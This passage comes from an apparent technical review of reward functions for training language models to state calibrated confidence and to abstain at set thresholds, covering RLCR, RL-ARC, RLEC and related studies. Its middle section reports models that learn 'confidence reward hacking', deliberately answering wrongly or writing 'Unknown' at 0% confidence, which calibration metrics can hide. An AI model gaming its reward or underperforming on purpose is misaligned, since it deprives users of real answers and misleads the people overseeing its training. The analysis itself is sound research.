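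| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness alone stated close to 100% confidence for nearly every answer, so its expected calibration error (ECE) matched its error rate. On HotpotQA, 37% of its answers were wrong and its ECE was 0.37. RLCR reduced the ECE to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

RLCR's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. A model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.24 on this test, and RLCR's was 0.21.

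On the unfamiliar datasets, where ECE averaged 0.21, the RLCR model's confidence was sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. The model got 12.1% of the questions right on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and 91.3% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. Its ECE was 0.34 on the first and 0.30 on the second. If it was consistently too confident on SimpleQA and not confident enough on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% and 61%, a difference of only 15 points when its accuracy differed by 79.

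Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, but made its replies less than half as long.

They also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which favours answering only when confidence is above a threshold of 50%. When told never to abstain and to state its confidence, this model had an ECE of 0.31 on HotpotQA. That is expected with a single threshold, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model had not been trained to state probabilities.

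RLCR also improves calibration in other models, though not equally. On HotpotQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B.

Stated confidence can also help choose among several answers. Across the seven datasets, majority voting was more accurate when Damani and colleagues weighted each vote by its confidence. But on unfamiliar questions, the confidences for competing answers often added up to more than 100%, even when only one could be right.

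### Mathematics and the cost of a warm-up

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems with numerical answers. RLCR again nearly matched the accuracy of correctness-only training (72.7% against 72.9%) and reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifiers did equally well on ECE and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

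RLCR's analyses of mathematical solutions tended to be generic. To improve them, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, had checked a solution step by step. This supervised warm-up raised the AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the ECE to 0.08, but it reduced accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

Much of this loss occurred because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put in numbers when the question was unrelated to mathematics raised accuracy to 49.8%. The ECE on those datasets then rose from 0.18 to 0.21, still below the 0.25 of RLCR without the warm-up.

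RLCR may slightly reduce accuracy even without a warm-up. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets and reported results for ten groups of questions sorted by difficulty. In nine of the ten groups, accuracy was 0.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower with RLCR's reward than with correctness-only training. RLCR's weaker reward for being right on hard questions could be one reason, but the differences are small and come from only four pairs of runs.

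### A confidence reward as an average of three-outcome rewards

RLCR's formula is a weighted average, over all answering thresholds, of the payoffs for correct, wrong and abstaining replies. Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the threshold. If a model states confidence c, its reply counts as an answer at every threshold below c and as an abstention at every threshold above c.

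Now give each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t). The weight falls in a straight line from 2 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1, and the total is 1, so this is a true average. The thresholds above c contribute nothing because abstaining earns 0. For a right answer, the average reward is

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × 1 dt = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

For a wrong answer, the factor (1 − t) cancels:

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) × (−t/(1 − t)) dt = −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c²

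These are exactly RLCR's rewards, so training with RLCR amounts to training for every penalty at once. The stated confidence determines at which penalties the model would have answered.

This also explains why overstating confidence lowers the reward. If p is 70% and the model states 90%, it chooses correctly at thresholds below 70% or above 90%, but between them it answers when it should abstain. Answering at a threshold t in that range loses (t − p)/(1 − t) points on average. Multiplying by the weight gives 2(t − p), and integrating from p to the stated confidence c gives (c − p)², the amount by which misreporting lowers RLCR's average reward.

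The weight 2(1 − t) is how much a user with threshold t counts when a correct answer is worth 1 point to everyone. Three-quarters of the weight goes to thresholds below 50%, where an error loses fewer points than a correct answer gains. Only 1% goes to thresholds above 90%, where the penalty λ is more than 9. The average penalty under this weight is 1.

RLCR therefore gives a model little incentive to distinguish fairly reliable answers from almost certain ones. Stating 99% confidence when the true chance of being correct is 95% lowers the average reward by only 0.0016. But a user who needs at least 97% certainty would accept such an answer, and under that user's scoring, accepting it would lose 0.67 points on average.

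Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same reward with equal weights in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They average payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, 2t − 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer over all thresholds. These are Kalai and colleagues' payoffs multiplied by 2(1 − t), plus 2t − 1. The multiplier replaces the unequal weights, and the added term averages to zero. The weighting therefore depends on how the payoffs are scaled. All thresholds count equally if right and wrong answers always differ by 2 points, while low thresholds count more if a correct answer always earns 1 point more than abstaining.

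Tan and colleagues prove that averaging over thresholds with any positive weights gives a reward that favours both accurate answers and accurate confidence. The choice of weights decides which mistakes matter most:

| Weight, if a correct answer is worth 1 | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Wrong answer stated at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(1 − t), as in RLCR | 2c − c² | −c² | −0.98 |
| Equal at every threshold | c | c + ln(1 − c) | −3.6 |
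| All at t = 50% | 1 if c is above 50%, otherwise 0 | −1 if c is above 50%, otherwise 0 | −1 |

The last row is the three-outcome reward with λ = 1, which treats 51% and 99% alike.

The reward in the second row punishes confident errors much more severely than RLCR's does. In most of Tan and colleagues' experiments, rewards closer to this one made models less overconfident. But on DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-3B solved 33% of the easiest group of problems when trained with this reward, compared with 51% when trained with RLCR's.

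The mathematics of proper scores is much older than language models. Tan and colleagues trace part of it to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill, who also considered adding a bonus when the correct answer was among the answers offered.

### Training the confidence and leaving the answer alone

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score without any reward for correctness. This would tempt a model to give answers it knows are wrong if the training also shaped its answers. They avoid this by splitting each reply into two steps:

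1. The model writes an answer, which the training then treats as fixed.
2. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and PPO rewards only this choice.

They limit how close the confidence can get to 0% or 100% when they calculate the score, so that the loss for a mistake stays finite.

On TriviaQA, this reduced the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The improvement was smaller for some other models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.13. The method can make a model's confidence more useful without making its answers more accurate, so it suits a model that already answers well enough.

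Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach. They started from their correctness-trained model and used the Brier score to reward only its analysis and confidence. On HotpotQA, the resulting model had an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.53, both worse than RLCR's 0.03 and 0.69. They suggest that correctness training may have made the model a poor starting point by leaving too little variety in its replies, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers help each other.

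The main alternative to teaching a model to state its confidence is to train a separate estimator. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared their method with a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. Wu and colleagues used PPO's value network, which estimates reward. The table compares the calibration error of such estimators with that of stated confidence. For Damani and colleagues, it uses the better of the two classifiers.

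| Study and training questions | Estimator, familiar questions | Stated confidence, familiar questions | Estimator, unfamiliar questions | Stated confidence, unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, TriviaQA | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 (MedQA) | 0.11 (MedQA) |
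| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.67 (SimpleQA) | 0.46 (SimpleQA) |

Wu and colleagues' figures use a smoothed version of ECE, so they can be compared only within their row. Separate estimators do about as well as stated confidence or better on familiar questions. Stated confidence has the smaller error on unfamiliar questions in every row, but it is still far from reliable on them. In the last row, the model answered only 6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, and the value network ranked its answers slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.70.

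### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce both the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar questions and RLCR's loss of accuracy. Their model states one confidence in its answer and another in the reasoning that led to it. The reward is the same as in RLCR, minus one of two penalties:

- If the answer is right, the penalty is 0.4 × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)².
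- If the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.15 × (reasoning confidence)².

The first penalty discourages high confidence in a right answer when the model has low confidence in the reasoning behind it. The second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Lee and Lee trained models on mathematics and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks and six others. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

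| Model and method | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE | Other accuracy | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Qwen, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
| Qwen, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Llama, correctness only | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.53 |
| Llama, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.28 |
| Llama, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.19 |

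RL-ARC beats RLCR in every column, though some of the differences could come from just a few answers. Two of the six mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each. If the averages weight all six equally, as they appear to, three extra correct answers on those two would account for RL-ARC's 1.7-point gain over RLCR on Qwen.

With the added penalties, the reward is also no longer a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model states about 47% confidence in the answer and 34% in the reasoning. This slight push towards caution could explain part of the lower calibration error on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident. The reward doesn't assess the reasoning, so the model's confidence in it is trained only on whether the final answer was right.

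Lee and Lee also tested each penalty separately on the unfamiliar benchmarks. The penalty for wrong answers alone reduced Qwen's ECE from 0.20 to 0.15, while the penalty for right answers alone gave 0.21. The first result is puzzling, because a model trained with only the wrong-answer penalty can avoid it by always stating 0% confidence in its reasoning, and the penalty then has no effect on the answer's confidence. The gain may come from an effect early in training or from chance variation between runs.

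In another test, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled the RL-ARC model's stated confidences among its answers. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, this raised the ECE only from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27. They take the difference as evidence that the confidences reflect individual questions, but they do so only slightly. Correctness-only training had an ECE of 0.50, so most of RL-ARC's improvement remains after shuffling. On those benchmarks, RL-ARC mainly lowered the model's overall confidence, and the stated confidences barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54).

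## Confidence rewards that make wrong answers profitable

RLCR gives 1 point for a correct answer in addition to the Brier score. If a trainer leaves out that point or gives it too little weight, a model can get a higher reward by answering wrongly on purpose and stating zero confidence.

### Points for failing on purpose

Suppose the reward is the Brier score alone, −(confidence − correctness)², and a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If it tries to answer and honestly states 30% confidence, it earns −0.49 when it is right and −0.09 when it is wrong, or −0.21 on average. If it writes "Unknown", which the grader marks as wrong, and states 0%, it always earns 0. A correct answer therefore earns less than either a wrong answer or "Unknown", so training makes correct answers less likely.

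If a model has probability p of being right, an honest attempt earns −p(1 − p) on average, which is negative unless p is 0 or 1. Even at p = 0.9, the average is −0.09, so failing on purpose still scores higher.

A model can also fail on purpose only some of the time. If it has a 40% chance of being right, it can write nonsense in half of its replies and state 20% confidence in all of them. Its average reward rises from −0.24 to −0.16, and its confidence is still perfectly calibrated because 20% of its replies are correct.

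Adding 1 point for a correct answer doesn't solve the problem for every scoring rule. With the logarithmic score, an answer given with stated confidence c then scores 1 + ln(c) if right and ln(1 − c) if wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence scores −0.61 when right and −0.22 when wrong, or −0.30 on average. It would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost 0% confidence, which scores almost 0. An honest attempt scores higher on average only when the model's chance of being right is above about 65%.

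Tan and colleagues call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. The model has in effect learned to abstain, but at a threshold nobody chose. When the reward is correctness plus the logarithmic score, a threshold of 65% corresponds to a penalty of λ = 1.8 for a wrong answer.

### A test at zero confidence

Tan and colleagues analyse any reward that pays f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. They set three requirements:

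- Interpretability: f rises with confidence and g falls.
- Proper scoring: for every p, the model earns most on average by stating c = p.
- Best effort: the average reward of an honest model rises with p.

Proper scoring already implies interpretability, as they also prove. Best effort is the requirement that rules out hacking.

Their theorem says that a reward with smooth f and g meets all three requirements exactly when two conditions hold. There must be a function s(c), never negative, such that

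f′(c) = (1 − c) × s(c) and g′(c) = −c × s(c)

and a right answer stated at 0% must earn at least as much as a wrong answer stated at 0%. (If a reward isn't defined at exactly 0%, its limit counts.)

The proof takes three steps:

1. The average reward for stating c is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c). Its slope in c is (p − c) × s(c), which is positive below p and negative above it, so honesty is best.
2. If the model is honest, its average reward changes with p at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Trying harder therefore pays as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same stated confidence.
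3. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the gap between them is smallest at 0%. If it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere.

Where s(c) is zero, the model can misstate its confidence without losing reward. This is true of a reward for correctness alone, which meets the requirements only weakly. If s(c) is positive everywhere, honesty and greater accuracy each strictly increase the expected reward. Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward that passes the test is an average over answering thresholds, as described earlier, plus one constant for a right answer and another, no larger, for a wrong one.

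The table shows the results of the test for the main rewards in their experiments. The last column gives the values of p at which failing on purpose earns a higher reward than an honest attempt.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Right and wrong at 0% | Failing pays if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | never |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0 and 0 | never |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0 and 0 | never |
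| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | −1 and 0 | below 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 1 + ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | −∞ and 0 | below 65% |
| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | −1 and 0 | below 100% |
| Logarithmic score only | ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | −∞ and 0 | below 100% |

RLCR only just passes. Damani and colleagues had already shown that 1 point for correctness is the minimum needed with the Brier score. They also showed that no finite number of points is enough with the logarithmic score, because its loss for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

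In practice, a trainer can limit the range of confidences. Tan and colleagues have the model state a whole number from 0 to 100, which they convert so that the lowest confidence is 1/202, or about 0.5%. If they also divide the logarithmic score by ln(202), about 5.3, a right answer at that confidence earns exactly 0 and a wrong one slightly less. The model then has no reason to fail on purpose, although it would have one under the same formula if confidence could go lower.

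### Models that gave up

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on the math datasets BigMath and DeepMath-103K, on HotpotQA, and on a modified HotpotQA with two of the ten documents removed. In the modified set, easy questions keep both relevant documents, medium ones lose one, and hard ones lose both. They also trained Qwen3-4B on two of these datasets and Gemma 4 E2B on one. None of the runs used group normalization.

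The table shows the share of replies from Qwen2.5-3B that were correct after training.

| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, medium | Modified HotpotQA, hard | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| RLCR | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score divided by 5.3 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |
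| Correctness plus doubled Brier score | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Training on either score alone reduced accuracy to nearly zero everywhere. Damani and colleagues saw the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. They started from a version that answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and trained its whole reply on the Brier score. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

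On the modified HotpotQA, the models gave up more often on harder questions. Compared with correctness-only training, training with the doubled Brier score led to about 16% fewer correct answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since failing on purpose is most advantageous on questions the model has little chance of getting right. By the end of training, some replies were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

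Two other language models judged whether each reply from Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 was a real attempt, a claim that the question lacked the necessary information, or some other kind of abstention. Tan and colleagues report that these models' results largely agree with the theory. Abstention stayed rare when the logarithmic score was divided by 5.3.

The theory is less successful at predicting where hacking occurs. Under the doubled Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer earns more reward than a real attempt on any question the model has less than a 50% chance of getting right. Yet the model kept trying on BigMath's hard questions, where training on correctness alone reaches 32% accuracy, and stopped trying entirely on DeepMath's easy ones, where it reaches 53%.

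Average accuracy may explain this. After correctness-only training, the model was right on about 67% of BigMath and 66% of HotpotQA, above both break-even points, 50% and 65%. It averaged about 42% on the modified HotpotQA and 39–53% in each difficulty group of DeepMath. The two hackable rewards did serious damage only on these last two datasets. Abstention collapse is similar, in that losses on hard questions also stop the model from answering easy ones. A hackable confidence reward again lets the model give up during training, so it may bring back the problem confidence rewards were supposed to remove. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and Tan and colleagues leave when hacking occurs to future work.

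Other experiments by Damani and colleagues fit the idea that difficulty matters. They built a guessing task in which a model sees up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. It may also reply −1, which is never correct. Even a good guesser is usually wrong. When the reward was correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model soon replied −1 with 0% confidence to nearly every question. With RLCR, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

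They trained Qwen2.5-7B on their own modified HotpotQA with the same logarithmic reward and saw no sign of hacking. The model still answered 59.5% of ordinary HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But those questions came with all the text needed to answer them, so the test could have missed a model that gave up mainly when documents were missing. Tan and colleagues' smaller model fell to 20.2% even on easy questions, which suggests that model size or training details also matter.

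### Why ordinary measurements can miss it

A trainer who looks only at calibration would prefer the model that no longer answers correctly. On BigMath, the model that Tan and colleagues trained on the Brier score alone had an expected calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.024 for RLCR. That 0.005 is the lowest confidence the model could state.

Overall accuracy can mislead too, because it may rise while the model is learning to fail on some questions. Qwen2.5-3B got 25% of BigMath right before reinforcement learning. Training with correctness plus the logarithmic score raised this to 63%, but training with correctness alone raised it to 67%. The hackable reward reduced the model's correct answers by about 15% on hard questions but only about 2% on easy ones, so comparing accuracy by difficulty is a better check than looking at the overall figure.

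### Giving up by design

A trainer may want the model to abstain when its chance of being right is low. To build this into a confidence reward, Tan and colleagues propose taking a safe reward, choosing a threshold t, and subtracting constants so that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when the model's stated confidence c equals t. For RLCR, a right answer then earns (1 − t)² − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns t² − c².

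They say that abstaining is then better than attempting an answer when confidence is below t, but the threshold is actually 2t. An honest attempt now earns (p − t)² on average, while answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence earns t², which is more whenever p is below 2t. With t at 25%, the model does best by abstaining whenever p is below 50%. That reward differs from the one with the doubled Brier score only in scale and an added constant. With t at 50%, the reward is equivalent to the Brier score alone, and the model never gains by answering.

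The mistake comes from considering only small changes in accuracy. Just above t, getting slightly better raises the reward, but giving up completely raises it more. A trainer could correct this by setting t to half the intended threshold, but the model would still risk collapse, as it does whenever it can abstain during training.

### Rewards that favour high or low confidence

The function s(c) determines whether a safe reward punishes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If a model states c instead of p, its expected reward falls by ∫ₚᶜ (t − p) s(t) dt. RLCR has s = 2 everywhere, so overstating and understating confidence by the same amount reduce the reward equally. If s is larger at high confidences, overstating reduces the reward more, so a model that is unsure of p does better to err toward understating its confidence.

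Tan and colleagues construct two families of rewards around RLCR. In Overconfidence-k, s(c) is proportional to 1/(1 + kc), so it is largest at low confidence. In Underconfidence-k, s(c) is proportional to 1/(1 + k(1 − c)), so it is largest at high confidence. As k grows, Overconfidence-k approaches correctness-only training and Underconfidence-k approaches the Brier-log hybrid.

The table lists the rewards in their intended order. The middle columns give the expected loss from misstating a true 70%, and the last gives the average confidence minus accuracy measured for Qwen2.5-3B on BigMath.

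| Reward | Loss from stating 90% | Loss from stating 50% | Measured overconfidence, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | 31.7 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 18.3 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | 3.8 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 1.5 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 1.9 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 |
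| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | 0.5 |

Measured overconfidence falls broadly in the intended order, but nearly all of the drop is at the top of the table. From Overconfidence-1 downwards, the differences are small and do not follow that order. The other models and datasets show a similar trend, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format.

The large effect at the top probably has more to do with the model's initial overconfidence than with the asymmetry. The model was about 70 points overconfident before reinforcement learning, and Overconfidence-1000 hardly penalizes errors in either direction. A reward that barely corrects confidence will leave most models overconfident, because they start that way.

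An average near zero can also hide large errors. The RLCR model's confidence was about 9 points too low on easy BigMath questions and, judging from the figures, nearly 20 points too high on hard ones. Choosing a different reward from the list shifts the average but doesn't by itself teach the model to tell easy questions from hard ones.

### How much a correct answer should earn

Let α be the number of points for a correct answer when the Brier score has a weight of 1. The average reward of an honest model is then

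αp − p(1 − p) = p² + (α − 1)p

and its slope is 2p + α − 1. Che and colleagues use this slope to compare different weights. At α = 0, it is negative for every p below 50%, so a model gains by getting worse at hard questions. Above α = 1, it is positive everywhere. At exactly 1, RLCR's value, it shrinks to zero as p approaches zero.

RLCR still passes Tan and colleagues' test because p² rises with p, but p² rises very slowly on the hardest questions. Raising p from 1% to 2% adds 0.0003 points to the average reward at α = 1 and 0.0103 at α = 2. If a model states 0% in all eight replies to a question and one is right, RLCR gives all eight a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from the correct one. With α = 2, the correct reply would earn 1 point more than the others.

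None of these three groups has shown that this matters in practice, because none compared α = 1 with a higher value while keeping everything else the same. Che and colleagues used α = 2 in all their language-model runs with confidence reports. Tan and colleagues tested the Brier score at α = 1 and the doubled score, which is equivalent to α = 0.5.

Tan and colleagues' results on DeepMath are the closest thing to evidence. In the table below, the second column gives the extra reward for being right when the model states 10% confidence, and the others give Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy.

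| Reward | Extra reward for being right at 10% | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.78 | 52.6% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score divided by 5.3 | 0.59 | 53.3% | 40.6% | 42.6% |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.33 | 53.2% | 40.5% | 41.7% |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.25 | 52.1% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| RLCR | 0.20 | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
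| Underconfidence-1 | 0.17 | 51.9% | 38.8% | 41.1% |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.11 | 33.1% | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Accuracy tends to be lower with rewards that give less for a correct answer at low confidence, which is consistent with the concern about α. But most of the differences are only a point or two. The hybrid's large drop could have another cause, since that reward deducts more than 4 points for a wrong answer at the highest confidence, and the models start out very overconfident. On the other three datasets, accuracy hardly varied among these rewards.

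Giving correctness more weight by shrinking the confidence term can also weaken the training of confidence. Dividing the logarithmic score by 5.3 prevented hacking, but on hard BigMath questions the model's confidence was 30 points too high, compared with 6 points for the undivided score. Che and colleagues instead add to the reward for correctness and leave the Brier term at full strength, which avoids this problem.

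## Serving users who bear different costs of error with one model

Training a model with a fixed penalty for wrong answers assumes that errors are equally harmful to every user. Someone settling a bet and a pharmacist checking a dose might ask the same question, but a wrong answer would do much more harm in the pharmacy. A company could train a separate model for each penalty, as Mohamadi and colleagues did, and send each user to the right one. A single model that adapts would be cheaper, and there are two main ways to build it. The prompt can state the penalty for an error and let the model decide whether to answer. Or the model can give a confidence with every answer, and users can choose a cut-off to filter out the doubtful ones.

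### Stated penalties without special training

Telling an ordinary model the penalty for a wrong answer does little to change its behavior, as Mohamadi and colleagues found with eleven leading models. Even the few that responded to the penalty on GPQA abstained far too rarely. DeepSeek-Chat, for example, declined 1.6% of the questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and 10.9% at a penalty of 100, when a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. The eleven models normally got 24–74% of these questions right.

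A model can still answer after its reasoning identifies grounds for abstaining. DeepSeek-V3 did this on a salary problem that left one person's pay rise unclear, where a wrong answer lost 5 points. Its reasoning included the ambiguity, the possible loss, and a draft reply of "I don't know" as the safest option. It then gave a wrong answer, 99,076.92.

Other models do adjust how often they abstain, but to the wrong level. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested for their Nature paper abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by refusing every question. Moon also cites *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

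The penalty for an error and the reward for abstaining both set the threshold for answering, so a model that calculated expected scores would respond to both. *I-CALM* (Zong and colleagues, 2026) studied stated payoffs like these. According to Moon's summary, the reward for abstaining affected which questions the models answered far more than the penalty did. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. If so, the models are probably reacting to a hint that abstaining is welcome, without working out a threshold.

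### Wording and numbers in twelve open models

Moon separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the number in it. The main tests used twelve checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, from three training stages of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompt instructed each model to abstain if its chance of being right was below t, and stated that abstaining would earn a fraction t of the credit for a correct answer. Wrong answers earned 0, so answering and abstaining had the same expected score when the chance of being right was exactly t. Half of the prompts had an extra line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain".

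The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

| Prompt | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised abstention by about 71 percentage points. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% slightly lowered abstention in both rows. The models declined just as often under a lenient rule as under a strict one, so someone who saw only the 91% might wrongly conclude that they were following a strict rule.

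Abstention had little room to rise once it reached 93%. But the number also had little effect on four other models that declined 38–66% of the questions with the extra line. Their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between the same two thresholds.

Individual decisions were also inconsistent. If a model's estimate of its chance of being right doesn't depend on the stated threshold, it should never decline a question at a 50% threshold and then answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%.

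Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer and the probability that it was correct, so the model only had to compare that probability with the threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. On a scale where a model that follows the threshold perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores it scores 0, the twelve models averaged 0.04. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but when it had to judge its own answers without being given the probability, the higher threshold raised its abstention by only 3.4 points.

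These are small models answering short factual questions, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. Still, the results show that a high abstention rate isn't evidence that a model follows the stated threshold.

### Early attempts to train the response

Wu and colleagues tried to teach Qwen3-4B-Instruct to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it along with the matching penalty, and used the same penalty in the reward.

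After up to 60 steps of GRPO, Wu and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. Its abstention and hallucination rates hardly depended on the stated threshold. It also declined to answer too many problems at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They describe these experiments as preliminary and attribute the results to noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

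Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success with Qwen3.5-4B on MATH. They sampled the penalty from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and stated it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with each higher penalty, but only by 8 percentage points in total, compared with 34 for models trained separately at each penalty. Much of that 34-point difference comes from the model trained with a penalty of 10, since the one trained with a penalty of 5 declined only 13% of the problems.

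A model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall than the one that saw the penalty in its prompt. This makes sense if the model mostly ignored the number. For a policy that behaves the same at every penalty, the expected reward is

share correct − (average penalty × share wrong)

which is exactly what training at 3.6 rewards. So there is an easy policy to learn, with a single threshold of 78%, and the model can improve on it only by connecting the number in the prompt to its decision.

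### What RLEC changes

In October 2026, He and colleagues reported that they had made this kind of training work. In their method, reinforcement learning with explicit confidence targets (RLEC), the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is at least t confident, and otherwise to say that it is not sure.

The earlier failure has been attributed to group normalization. When a group of replies has only two distinct rewards, normalization cancels the size of the penalty. If the stated threshold affects training mainly through that size, the model learns nothing about the threshold from most groups.

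Leaving out the normalization creates another problem. The penalty t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the threshold approaches 100%, so questions with high thresholds can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC therefore multiplies all the payoffs by (1 − t)^b, where b is a number the trainer chooses:

- A correct answer earns (1 − t)^b.
- A wrong answer loses t × (1 − t)^(b − 1).
- An abstention earns 0.

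If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

(1 − t)^(b − 1) × (p − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t, whatever the value of b. Changing b therefore leaves the best policy alone and only changes how much each threshold counts in training.

| Stated threshold | Correct, b = 0 | Wrong, b = 0 | Correct, b = 1 | Wrong, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −0.11 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
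| 50% | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 1 | −9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

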